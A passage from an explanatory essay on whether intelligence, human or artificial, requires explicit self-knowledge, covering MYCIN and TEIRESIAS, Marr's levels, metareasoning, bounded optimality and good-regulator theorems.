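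People aren't good at judging their own self-monitoring either. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, compared people's answers to a questionnaire about how well they monitor themselves with their confidence ratings on a perceptual task and a reasoning test. Those who rated their self-monitoring higher tended to be worse at it. Expertise can also mislead people about their own memory. *A Special Issue Introduction*, which opens a collection of studies on metacognition and intelligence, describes people who remembered facts best in the subjects they knew most about but were also most overconfident there, because they judged whether they would remember a particular fact by their general familiarity with the subject.

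So efficient self-monitoring is not a large part of human intelligence. But these studies can't show that people could be intelligent without any self-monitoring, because every participant had some. Similarly, differences in lung capacity among healthy people may be unrelated to their intelligence, even though people need lungs to stay alive and think.

### Whether second thoughts deserve special trust

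People who think self-knowledge is indispensable often mean stepping back from a belief and asking whether one has good reason to hold it, which is more deliberate than giving a confidence rating. Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers have greatly overrated this activity. Suppose we shouldn't trust a belief until we have checked it, because the processes that produce beliefs are fallible. Checking is also fallible, so we would have to check the check, and so on without end. If we may stop at some point and rely on an unchecked process, it is unclear why we couldn't have relied on the original one.

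Kornblith also draws on psychology to argue that reflection can make people more confident without making them more accurate. A shopper who asks herself why she prefers the stockings on the right will probably credit their quality. She then feels that she has examined her preference, although she never considered its real cause.

The best reply is that a check can be useful without being more reliable than the thing it checks. Suppose someone answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. She then doubts 12 of her 20 wrong answers and 24 of her 80 right ones. Her second thoughts are correct in only 68 of the 100 cases, so they are less reliable than her answers. But if she looks up the 36 answers she doubts and corrects the mistakes, she will have 92 right. Looking up 36 answers at random would have given her about 87. For her doubts to help, she only has to doubt a larger share of her wrong answers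 than of her right ones. She doesn't need to check the doubts first, so there is no regress.

Checks sometimes don't help, as Koriat found with his misleading questions. They help when they add information that the original process left out, and the shopper's reflection on the stockings added nothing about their position.

Kornblith could accept all this, since he doesn't claim that reflection is useless. He could add that in such cases people correct their answers because they get new information, which need not be about themselves. A friend with an encyclopedia could have corrected the same answers. But some of the information that people need is about themselves. Mazor's shopper who can't smell a durian has to find out whether her nose is working, and she won't learn that by sniffing for durians again. Her check on her nose is as fallible as any other perception, but she needs it because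 it tells her about her nose.

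## What a machine with self-knowledge can show about the human mind

Barr's case for the explanatory claim drew on programs as well as everyday experience. MYCIN could not justify its advice until its programmers gave it commands for tracing its own reasoning, which displayed the rules it had actually used. People justify their advice all the time, but not necessarily by tracing their reasoning. The shoppers who chose between identical stockings apparently gave reasons by thinking of something plausible. So a program may need self-knowledge to explain itself even if people produce their explanations in some other way.

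A working program can help show that a mechanism is possible, that it is enough to produce some behavior, or that people actually use it. Explaining the human mind requires showing that people use the mechanism, which no program can do without evidence about people.

We can use a working machine to rebut an argument that something is impossible. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle objected that if we explain one mental process by others, we then have to explain those, and so on forever. According to *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, cognitive psychologists avoid this regress by breaking each process into simpler ones, until they reach some that a physical device can carry out. Self-knowledge seems especially open to Ryle's objection, because whatever examines the mind seems to need a mind of its own. TEIRESIAS is a counterexample, because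 it examined MYCIN's rules using templates that specified little more than the order of a function's arguments.

TEIRESIAS also showed that such descriptions are enough to explain MYCIN's conclusions, though they might not be enough for everything a person knows. The blog post *What cognitive science can learn from AI* warns that the best solution to a toy problem may not be the best one at scale.

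### The same answer by different routes

In *Representing Visual Information*, David Marr separated what a system computes, and why, from how it does so. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The mathematics defines the result, but there are several ways to get it, including a fast digital algorithm and an optical device. Marr's later scheme has three levels, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to both minds and machines. The computational level covers the problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level the representations and steps a system uses, and the implementation level the physical parts that carry them out.

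In Barr's example, the computational problem is to decide whether memory is worth searching. His claim is hardly controversial at this level, because people plainly make such decisions. The claim is stronger at the algorithmic level, where it implies that people decide by using representations of their own knowledge. A program might make the same decisions by a quite different method.

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) describes a formula, a piece of retina and a silicon chip that all perform roughly the same computation. He adds that the choice of algorithm depends partly on the hardware, which is a reason to be careful when using examples from engineering to explain the mind. Looking up an exact entry in a list is easy for a digital computer, but a network of neurons may be better suited to comparing a cue with many memories at once.

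The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. In the early 1970s, psychiatrists could not reliably tell conversations with PARRY, a program that imitated a person with paranoid schizophrenia, from conversations with real patients. Such a test can show weak equivalence at most. The specialists who rated MYCIN's prescriptions also compared outputs, so their high ratings were no evidence that doctors reason with rules, let alone with meta-rules.

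To find out which procedure people use, psychologists look at its side effects: which problems take longer, what mistakes people make and what intermediate steps they go through.

### Two programs that don't know Paul Newman's number

Suppose two programs store phone numbers for the same 500 people. They also store other facts, for example that Paul Newman was a film actor. When asked for someone's number, each prints either the number or "I don't know".

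The directory program keeps a list of everyone whose number it has. If a name is on the list, the program fetches the number; otherwise, it prints "I don't know".

The familiarity program gives each name a strength instead of keeping such a list. The strength rises every time the name comes up in any context. If the strength is below a cut-off, the program prints "I don't know" at once. Otherwise it searches for a number, and prints "I don't know" if it finds none.

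As long as the names of all 500 people have strengths above the cut-off, the two programs give the same answer to every question, so they are weakly equivalent. But only the directory is an explicit record of what the program knows. A name's strength reflects how often the program has encountered it, and fixed code uses that strength as a sign that a search is worthwhile.

The programs differ in how long they take. The directory program can reject Newman as quickly as a complete stranger, because neither is on its list. The familiarity program rejects the stranger at once but takes longer over Newman, whose name is familiar enough to trigger a search. People's response times look more like the familiarity program's. They were quicker to say they didn't know whether Ann Landers had a law degree than whether she had a journalism degree, about which they knew something relevant.

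To compare the programs' mistakes, we can have each one predict, before it searches, whether it will find a number. Then we show both of them an obscure name twenty times, without a number. The directory program still correctly predicts failure, because its list hasn't changed. The familiarity program now predicts success, but searches and finds nothing. Both still print "I don't know", so we can't tell them apart by their answers. People make the same mistake as the familiarity program, as they did when they tried to recall the answer to 17 × 23 after seeing those numbers in other problems.

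Barr's other example, the name on the tip of your tongue, doesn't help us choose between the programs, because either a directory or a familiar question could produce the feeling.

A defender of the directory could change the program to fit the response times. For example, if it looked names up letter by letter, it would take longer to reject a name that nearly matched one on the list. Timing evidence often fits more than one process. Saul Sternberg had people memorize a short list and then say whether a test item was on it. If they checked the items one at a time and stopped at a match, they would check only half the list on average before a "yes". Each extra item should then add half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no". But each item added the same amount to both, so Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list every time. A process that checks all the items at once, but works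 more slowly on longer lists, could produce the same times. *Cognitive Architectures*, from the same textbook, uses Sternberg's experiment to show how psychologists can infer different processes from the same results.

The mistakes are harder to explain away. To reproduce them, the directory would need entries that grow stronger whenever a name comes up, even if the program learns no number, and that would effectively make it a familiarity signal.

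*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises another objection, that response times and verbal reports can't decide between computational models unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state. This is serious for predictions about timing, which depend on how long the brain takes over each step. It matters less for the prediction that repeating a name will mislead people, because that prediction doesn't depend on timing. Still, evidence from the brain can help when behavior is ambiguous, as it did when Grogan and colleagues compared two accounts of confidence.

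### What we learn by building

Someone writing a program has to be exact about things that a theory in words can leave vague. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Wendy Lehnert, who made this case in 1977. She thought it was hard to design an experiment on how people answer a question as simple as "What's your name?". But a researcher can write a program that answers such questions, run it and see where it breaks down.

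Barr's argument about memory shows the value of this approach. A theory of storage and retrieval describes how facts get into memory and how questions bring them out. Anyone who programs it also has to decide what happens when a fact was never stored, so the program needs a rule for when to stop looking. Barr found a real gap in the theory, although he was wrong to think that only a record of memory's contents could fill it.

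This is an argument for specifying a theory exactly, which a psychologist can sometimes do on paper. Ulric Neisser, whose 1967 book helped define cognitive psychology, took ideas from programming but advised against simulations, which he thought were far too simple to represent human thought adequately. Running a program is most useful when its consequences are too complicated to work out by hand.

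Barr conceded that the meta-knowledge in the programs of his day was very different from the human abilities he was writing about, so he could not have used those programs as evidence of how people know what they know. He got from them a precise idea of what meta-level knowledge could be, but the evidence that people have it must come from psychology.

### The case against building as explanation

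Van Rooij and colleagues use "makeism" for the view that building a cognitive ability is enough to explain it. Some makeists also think that building it is necessary. One of the main objections to makeism is that there are many ways to perform the same function. A computer can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order, or by inserting each item into its proper place among those it has already sorted. People, water pipes or brains could also carry out either procedure. If there were ten possible procedures and ten physical ways to carry out each one, a hundred theories would fit the same sorted list. More evidence can rule out some of these theories, but never all of them.

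This is a good objection to the claim that TEIRESIAS explains human self-knowledge simply because it works. Programs can still be useful to psychologists, though. Van Rooij and colleagues accept simulations that test whether a mechanism could produce a phenomenon, and they think exact computational theories are valuable even if nobody builds anything.

They also argue that it isn't feasible to build human-like minds by machine learning. In their proof, an imaginary engineer has perfect examples of situations and of how people behave in them, drawn from a distribution *D*. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that does something a person might do in a new situation *s* slightly more often than chance would predict:

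Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, *B*ₛ is the set of human ones in situation *s*, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. The margin *ε*(*n*) can shrink as *n* grows, though not too quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues show that any method that could do this in feasible time for every *D* would also solve another problem known to be intractable. They conclude that any AI system built in the near future can be at best a "decoy" that will mislead us about human thought.

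Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof treats *D* as an almost arbitrary distribution. Some distributions are practically impossible to learn, such as those produced by certain cryptographic functions. But human behavior is highly structured (for example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess), and the proof doesn't show that it is one of the hard cases. The same reasoning would imply that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones, even though that is easy to learn. Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, but it doesn't show that machines can learn human behavior.

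But the objection to makeism doesn't depend on the proof. Even a machine that behaved exactly like a person could work differently.

### When nobody designed the meta level

Davis knew that TEIRESIAS had a meta level, because he had written it. The makers of a large language model don't have this advantage, because they choose only the general design of a neural network and a goal for its training, which is mainly to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody writes the resulting procedure. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to identify how a network reaches its decisions. Ku and colleagues compare the makers to psychologists, who have always had to study minds they did not design.

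If such a network answers "I don't know" when asked for Paul Newman's phone number, it may have something like a directory or a familiarity signal. Or it may have learned that people usually give that answer when asked for a film star's number, which is object-level knowledge because it is about other people. Until researchers find out which is true, they can't use the network to explain how people know what they don't know, because they would only be explaining one unknown procedure by another.

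Ku and colleagues suggest studying networks with the methods psychologists use on people, including analyzing their errors. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model released in 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29. A program that simply counted wouldn't show this gap, which probably arises because "30" is more common in the text the model learned to predict. Researchers can also record and alter the activity inside a network to see what changes, which is much harder to do with a brain. But many companies keep the inner workings of their leading models private, so outsiders can often study only how those models behave.

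Some psychologists already use trained networks to model the mind. Yovel (2025) recommends this because AI can now produce human-like representations of what people see and think about. But researchers have to test the similarity at each of Marr's levels. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* points out that a system could reach human-like judgments through internal representations that are nothing like ours. An article from Radboud University compares AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone understood what caused them. A network that predicted exactly when people would say "I don't know" could likewise fail to explain why they say it.

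Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list metacognition among ten faculties on which to compare AI systems with people in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind. They deliberately assess what a system can do rather than how it does it. That makes sense for measuring ability, but a high score on metacognition wouldn't show that the system has an explicit meta level, or that it monitors itself as people do.

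Trained networks could nevertheless provide evidence that TEIRESIAS could not. Davis gave his program a meta level because he expected it to be useful. If a network trained only for another task developed one, this would suggest that self-knowledge helps with that task. It would also suggest why people might have self-knowledge, if they face similar tasks. This inference is weaker for language models, because they learn from text in which people constantly say what they know, what they have forgotten and how sure they are. A model could learn to talk this way without monitoring anything.

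## Arguments that general intelligence needs an explicit self-model, and the replies

If a network developed a meta level while learning some other task, that would suggest self-knowledge is useful. The claim that general intelligence needs an explicit self-model is much stronger, because it rules out any generally intelligent machine without one. People have based arguments for this claim, or something close to it, on the definition of general intelligence, what learning requires, the problems a robot will face and the limits on any agent's time.

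These arguments often show only that a machine needs some kind of self-knowledge. A robot that carries boxes might have a record that it can lift 20 kilograms, consult it before accepting a job, and lower the figure when a motor wears out. That record is part of an explicit self-model. Alternatively, training might have given the robot a habit of refusing boxes that look heavy. The habit fits the robot's strength, so we could call it an implicit self-model, but the robot has no record to consult or correct. Or the robot might try every box and put it down if it senses too much strain in its arm, which is only self-monitoring. The robot could be good at carrying boxes in all three cases.

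### Whether the definition settles the question

According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud and Shane Legg independently came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could do essentially any work that otherwise needs human intelligence. Legg suggested it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which took it as its title. The book described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to solve many kinds of problem and learn to solve new ones.

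The book's definition of AGI requires self-understanding, but this is only a choice about how to use the term. A machine that could do every job a capable person can do but had no self-understanding could be an AGI by Gubrud's definition and not by Goertzel's. Which definition we use doesn't affect what the machine can do. Self-understanding also need not mean having an explicit self-model.

Legg also co-wrote the Google DeepMind framework. Its account of metacognition includes whether a system's confidence matches how often it is right, whether it notices its errors and whether it chooses a suitable way to learn. The framework does not require any particular mechanism, so a system could do well on all of this through good habits and self-monitoring.

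Burnell and colleagues make one claim that could support the view that general intelligence needs an explicit self-model. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the framework's ten faculties, which include metacognition, will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. But they say researchers still have to test how each faculty relates to real-world performance, and they think some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for machines. Even if they are right about metacognition, their claim is about how well a system monitors and manages itself, which it might do without an explicit self-model.

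They also remark that knowledge of one's own abilities and limits could be considered a special case of knowledge about the world. A machine that can learn about any other machine could presumably learn about itself in the same way. Every generally intelligent machine might then develop an explicit self-model, but as a result of its intelligence rather than a precondition for it.

### Whether learning without a teacher requires it

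Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, argues that a machine can't learn in a general way without explaining things to itself. Thórisson (2021), in *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, is concerned with machines that learn about unfamiliar things without a teacher. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The world contains far more than any learner can observe, so a general learner will keep meeting new things, and some of its first ideas about them will be wrong.
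2. It will therefore have conflicting hypotheses, and has to work out which are most useful.
3. To do so, it must weigh the evidence for each hypothesis, which amounts to looking for the best explanation.
4. It can do this only if it can pick out individual hypotheses and inspect them, so it needs some capacity for reflection.

A household robot might find that a lamp won't light and form two hypotheses, that the bulb has failed and that the socket is faulty. If it tries the bulb in another lamp and the bulb lights, it can drop the first hypothesis. To do this, it has to keep the two hypotheses separate and apply the evidence to the right one. But both hypotheses are about the lamp, and so is the evidence. The robot does not have to represent the fact that it has hypotheses, because fixed code could compare them, just as fixed code in MYCIN added up the evidence for different organisms. So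 the argument supports having separate hypotheses about the world but doesn't establish a need for a self-model.

Thórisson comes close to accepting this when he says that a rabbit finding its way through a forest also relies on internal explanations, though it may have no access to the processes that produce them. If so, explanation can be implicit. He also considers the objection that machines might learn without reasoning, and replies that any method that ranks hypotheses by the evidence does the equivalent of reasoning. This reply makes his hypothesis easier to defend but also less demanding, since a neural network that ranked hypotheses implicitly would satisfy it.

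Thórisson also argues that a learner needs to keep track of how and why it acquired its knowledge, because it may have several ways of finding explanations and some will work better than others. Suppose the household robot records that its diagnoses are usually right when it swaps parts one at a time and usually wrong when it goes by appearance. If it can use this record to change how it investigates, the record is explicit meta-knowledge.

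But the robot could come to prefer the better method without such a record. Training could strengthen whichever method led to success, until swapping parts became a habit. This might take thousands of repairs, whereas a robot with a record could change its approach after a few failures. Explicit self-knowledge might therefore make learning much faster, but Thórisson doesn't show that general learning is impossible without it. His group has tested a system built on similar ideas in tasks involving people and robots. The tests show that his approach can work, but they don't rule out others.

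He also argued in 2021 that neural networks can't learn in this cumulative way, because their training happens all at once and then stops. Burnell and colleagues noted in 2026 that many systems still learn only during training or from the material in front of them. This limitation is real, but it mainly concerns retaining new knowledge, and a machine could learn a new fact about lamps every day without knowing anything about itself.

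### Whether a robot has to reason about its own mind

Sonntag (2008), in *On Introspection, Metacognitive Control and Augmented Data Mining Live Cycles*, reports that John McCarthy considered introspection essential for human-level intelligence, not just a by-product of it. McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, argued that robots will need to know quite a lot about their own mental structures to do the tasks people give them in the everyday world. He gave the example of a robot that will often have to conclude that it can't answer a question from memory and must look for information elsewhere. As it stands, this example doesn't require explicit self-knowledge, because a robot could look elsewhere by habit whenever a memory search fails.

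In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) doubted that self-awareness would be useful to a program that just computes an answer, and thought it more likely to help one that keeps running. He wanted a proof-search program to be able to detect that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas (intermediate results). But simple self-monitoring might be enough for this, since the program could count how many of its recent lemmas were redundant and restart the search when there were too many.

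He also gave an example that is harder to explain away. One machine knows that it will notice if its battery is low. Another knows that it might not notice, perhaps because a sensor is broken. If neither gets a warning, the first can conclude that its battery is fine, but the second can't. Mazor's shopper made the same kind of inference when she couldn't smell a durian and wondered whether her nose was working.

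A designer could give the second machine a habit for this situation, such as recharging every four hours if the battery sensor is broken. But a robot with 20 parts that can each fail has more than a million combinations of working and broken parts, too many for anyone to prepare a separate habit for each. If the robot represents which parts are broken and what each part does, it can work out the consequences of a combination it has never met.

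This is a good argument for an explicit self-model, because the robot has to combine facts about itself with each other and with facts about its task. A critic could reply that a trained network might also handle new combinations of faults without anything that looks like a list of broken parts. But the network would still need information about which parts were broken. If the rest of the network could read that information, combine it with other knowledge and update it, the information would be explicit, whatever its form. The critic therefore has to show that the network could succeed while using this information only in fixed ways.

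McCarthy saw no need for a separate mechanism for self-observation. He considered being aware that one is hot much like being aware that the room is hot. He also did not want to copy human self-awareness, because he regarded many aspects of it as "bugs".

### Problems that have no reliable method

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that metacognition matters most for problems that nobody can solve by straightforward analysis. Some involve values that people can't put on a single scale. In others, nobody can list the possible outcomes, the situation is far outside past experience, or the best answer would take an impossible amount of computation.

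People deal with such problems by using rules of thumb and telling themselves stories about what causes what, but these strategies often conflict. Johnson and colleagues describe Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who could either trust her own judgment or consult a much more junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. They think the role of metacognition in such cases is to get the information a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result isn't absurd.

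Daphne probably uses explicit self-knowledge here, because she compares what she knows about the patient with what her colleague knows. But she could make the same choice without assessing her own knowledge, by following the rule "ask whoever has treated this patient the longest". Johnson and colleagues themselves point out that simple rules often work well because they use only the most relevant information and are less likely to pick up accidental patterns in past experience. A simple rule for choosing between strategies could have the same advantage over a detailed self-model. A self-model also comes from past experience, so it can be wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

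They also concede that machines may need less metacognition than people do, or a different kind. People use much of theirs to save scarce mental resources, while a machine with plenty of computing power might just think for longer. But computing power costs money, and more of it can't supply missing information. The authors expect better metacognition to make AI systems more robust, cooperative and safe, and easier to understand. These are reasons to build it, but they don't show that a machine needs it to be generally intelligent.

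*Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) discusses a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on its past hiring decisions and that discriminated by gender for technical jobs. Lewis and Sarkadi argue that the tool had no chance of stopping or correcting itself because it could not reflect on what it was doing. A record of its own recommendations might have exposed the pattern, but an outside auditor could have kept the same record. Correcting itself would also have required knowledge that such discrimination is wrong, which is not a fact about the tool.

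### Whether limited time makes it necessary

Thinking uses time and energy that an agent could spend on acting. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, therefore treats computations as internal actions that compete with external ones, such as opening a door. In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out how an agent could decide whether a computation is worth doing. Its value is the average improvement in the agent's choice, minus the cost of the computation. For a choice between options A and B, where the computation would reveal the value of both and has a cost of *c*, this is

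E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]) − *c*,

where E means the average over what the agent thinks might be true.

Suppose A is worth 10, and B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that has to choose now should take A. If the agent first finds out what B is worth, it can take B when B is worth 14 and A otherwise, which raises its average result to 12. If finding out reduces the result by 1, the average is still 11, so the agent should find out. If it reduces the result by 3, the average is only 9, so the agent should take A straight away. If B were worth either 4 or 8, finding out would be useless even if it didn't reduce the result, because the agent would take A in both cases.

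To do this calculation, an agent has to predict its own thinking, including how long it will take and how likely it is to change the agent's mind. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes work on such an agent for a high-stakes medical domain. The agent uses incomplete information about its own problem-solving performance to decide how much effort to make before acting. The argument for necessity is that every real agent has limited resources, and a general agent faces too many kinds of problem to think for a fixed time about each, so it must estimate the value of its own computations, which requires a self-model.

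But the estimate also takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. In the example, finding out B's value improves the result by only 1 after subtracting the 1 spent on finding out. An agent that spent more than 1 deciding whether to find out would have done better to take A at once. It could first consider whether that decision was worth making, but this would also take time.

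Practical programs therefore take shortcuts, so a program can represent its own thinking explicitly and still manage it badly. One shortcut is to consider only the benefit of a single further step of thinking, which can make the program stop too early. Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is the sum of two parts, each worth 1 or 6 with equal chance. If the program checks one part and finds a 6, B's average value is only 9.5, so it would still take A. A single check therefore looks worthless. But if it checks both parts, there is a one-in-four chance that B turns out to be worth 12, which raises the average result to 10.5. At a cost of 0.1 per check, the program should start checking, but it never will if it looks only one step ahead.

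### Letting training decide when to think

Russell and Subramanian propose a different standard. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program that its hardware could run in its environment. In symbols, the best program is

*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all programs *l* that machine *M* can run,

where *V* is the average result of running *l* on *M* in environment *E*. A designer or a training process looks for this program in advance, so the agent doesn't have to find the best computation every time it makes a decision.

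If an agent often faces the choice between A and B, and finding out B's value always lowers its utility by 1, the best program always finds out. If the loss varies and the program can observe it, the best program finds out whenever the loss is below 2. It doesn't calculate the value of its own thinking, because the threshold of 2 already reflects that calculation. Such a program has at most an implicit self-model. Russell and Subramanian would not consider this a defect, since they judge an agent first by its behavior and don't require it to think. They constructed provably bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines and illustrated the method with an automated mail-sorting facility.

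This shows that limited resources don't automatically make an explicit self-model necessary. For some hardware and environments, the best program might still have one.

Bounded optimality is also harder to apply to general intelligence than to mail. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist, notes that the standard depends on which problems we expect an agent to face, and that it isn't obvious how to choose them. He adds that finding the best program is usually intractable even when we know the problems. Suppose the agent with a cut-off of 2 meets a new choice in which B is worth 4 or 40. Without more information, it should take B, which is worth 22 on average. Finding out B's value first would raise its average result to 25, so it should be willing to give up as much as 3 to find out, but its cut-off stops it at 2. An agent that could calculate the value of its own thinking would adjust. Such cases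 matter because general intelligence includes tasks that nobody prepared the system for.

A system can learn through training when to plan and when to act. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) considers a robot that crosses a radioactive area. Stopping to plan in a dangerous spot exposes the robot to radiation, so it should plan in safer places and keep moving through dangerous ones. Budd and colleagues train a controller to decide at each step whether to plan further or to act. The trained controller takes little computation to consult and did better than existing methods on two sets of problems. But the training requires a known range of problems. The controller also uses self-knowledge, since its inputs can include facts about the planner, such as the size of its search tree or how much the latest planning step changed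 its estimates.

An agent needs some signal of how its own thinking is going whenever its best decision depends on that. Suppose two identical robots are in identical surroundings, but one has a good plan and the other has barely started planning. The first should move and the second may need to think, so their surroundings alone don't determine what each should do. The argument from limited resources therefore makes a good case for self-monitoring. But the trained controller uses its information about the planner for only one purpose, and it has no general picture of what the robot can do.

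### Ryle, Brooks and Dreyfus

Gilbert Ryle's regress argument has more force against the claim that general intelligence needs an explicit self-model than against machines that examine themselves, an objection TEIRESIAS helped to answer. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently only if they first consider what to do. People can also consider things intelligently or stupidly, so if considering something intelligently required first considering how to do it, they would never get started. An agent that had to consult a self-model before every intelligent act would have the same problem, because it could also consult the self-model well or badly.

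The regress argument shows that every intelligent system must do some things well without consulting a model of itself. MYCIN could have had meta-rules about its meta-rules, but fixed code would still have had to apply the highest ones. The argument refutes only the most extreme version of the necessity claim, because it doesn't show that a system could manage without ever consulting a self-model.

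The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a more practical objection in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). He built mobile robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors fairly directly. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third made it head for distant places. The robot had no central model of its surroundings or itself. Brooks argued that it is better to use the world as its own model, which a robot can do by sensing an obstacle again instead of looking it up on a map. Russell and Subramanian deliberately made their definition of an agent broad enough to include robots of this kind.

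Brooks's robots show that a machine can behave sensibly in a real building without an explicit self-model. But they performed a far narrower range of tasks than general intelligence requires, and sensing the world again helps only with things that are there to sense. McCarthy's machine can't read its broken battery sensor again to find out what the sensor would have reported. It has to reason about something that didn't happen, which requires knowing something about itself.

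The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his objection on human skill. He and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that beginners follow rules, while experts respond to a situation without working out what to do. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it, and may do it worse if she starts to. This is good evidence that people can perform a skill well without consulting an explicit model of their abilities at the time. It is weaker evidence about what their brains are doing, because it relies largely on how expert performance feels, and people have limited access to their own mental processes.

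McCarthy could accept much of this. In one of his examples, Pat is driving to work by habit when he realizes that he needs cigarettes and is about to pass a shop that sells them. He doesn't need to think about how he drives, but he has to connect what he is doing with what he wants to stop at the shop. Explicit self-knowledge may also help people or machines learn a skill that they later use without it, as with the one-armed robot that learned to leave the refrigerator open.

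Skill also helps least with unfamiliar tasks, as does a cut-off that training has fixed in advance. The best case for an explicit self-model is therefore that a general agent must cope with situations for which it has no good habits. McCarthy's robot with broken parts and Thórisson's learner that compares its own methods both support this case. The rest of Thórisson's argument requires at most implicit self-knowledge, while the arguments from limited time and from problems without a reliable method mainly support good self-monitoring. Even the robot with broken parts shows only that an explicit self-model would be a very efficient solution. Showing that it is necessary would require proving that every sufficiently capable agent has one. Experiments that compare machines with and without self-models can at least test how much difference it makes.

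## What the mathematics of ideal and capable agents implies about self-models

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seemed to have proved the claim in their paper's title, that a good regulator always has to be a model of whatever it regulates. A regulator is anything that keeps something else within limits, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Nelson and Narens relied on this result when they argued that the meta level needs a model of the object level. If the title's claim were true, any machine that regulates its own reasoning would have to contain a model of that reasoning.

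### Why a good regulator may have only a trivial model

Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less than their paper's title claims. They counted a regulator as a model if it behaves like a simplified version of the system it regulates. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) says they proved this only for good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the proof establishes only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A heater that never switches off meets that condition, so it would count as a model of a room if it happened to keep the room at the right temperature.

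Virgo and colleagues proved a different theorem, which covers every good regulator. They count certain combined states of the agent and its environment as good. The agent is a good regulator if some of those good states form a set that the agent and its environment never leave once in it. An observer can use this set to assign beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in a certain internal state, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with that internal state. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and gets readings from its sensors.

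Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees by heating whenever the temperature is below 22. An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is between 19 and 22 degrees when the heating is on, and between 22 and 25 when it is off. But these beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the thermostat. A doorstop is also a good regulator, because it keeps a door open. It has only one internal state, so under the theorem it has a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with the evidence.

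In their theorem, the agent always models its environment, even when it is regulating itself. An animal that keeps its body temperature steady therefore has beliefs about its surroundings. Nelson and Narens could reply that the object level is the meta level's environment. The theorem would then guarantee that the meta level has a model of the object level. But this model might be as trivial as the doorstop's, and the system might be unable to consult it.

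### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues obtained a stronger result for agents that can pursue many different goals. Their environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent can get from any state to any other. *P* is the probability that an action in one state leads to a given next state. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle. The agent's chance of achieving any goal within that depth must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, where *δ* is the failure rate.

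For any such agent with *n* greater than 1, an outsider can estimate *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *P* = 0.5, *n* = 51 and *δ* = 0, the top of the fraction is 0.5 and the bottom is 50, so the error is at most √0.01, or 0.1, and the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent did only half as well as possible (*δ* = 0.5), the limit on the error would rise to about 0.14. If it could handle goals with 201 sub-goals and did as well as possible (*δ* = 0), the limit would fall to 0.05.

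For example, suppose a robot is pushing a sticky door that opens with probability *P* on each push. We tell it to push the door 50 times and give it two ways to succeed: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The robot has to commit to one of these with its first move. If the door opens about half the time, the robot should choose "more than *r*" when *r* is 5 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 45. We repeat the question with different values of *r* to find where the robot switches. A perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, so if it switches near 25, we can infer that *P* is about 0.5.

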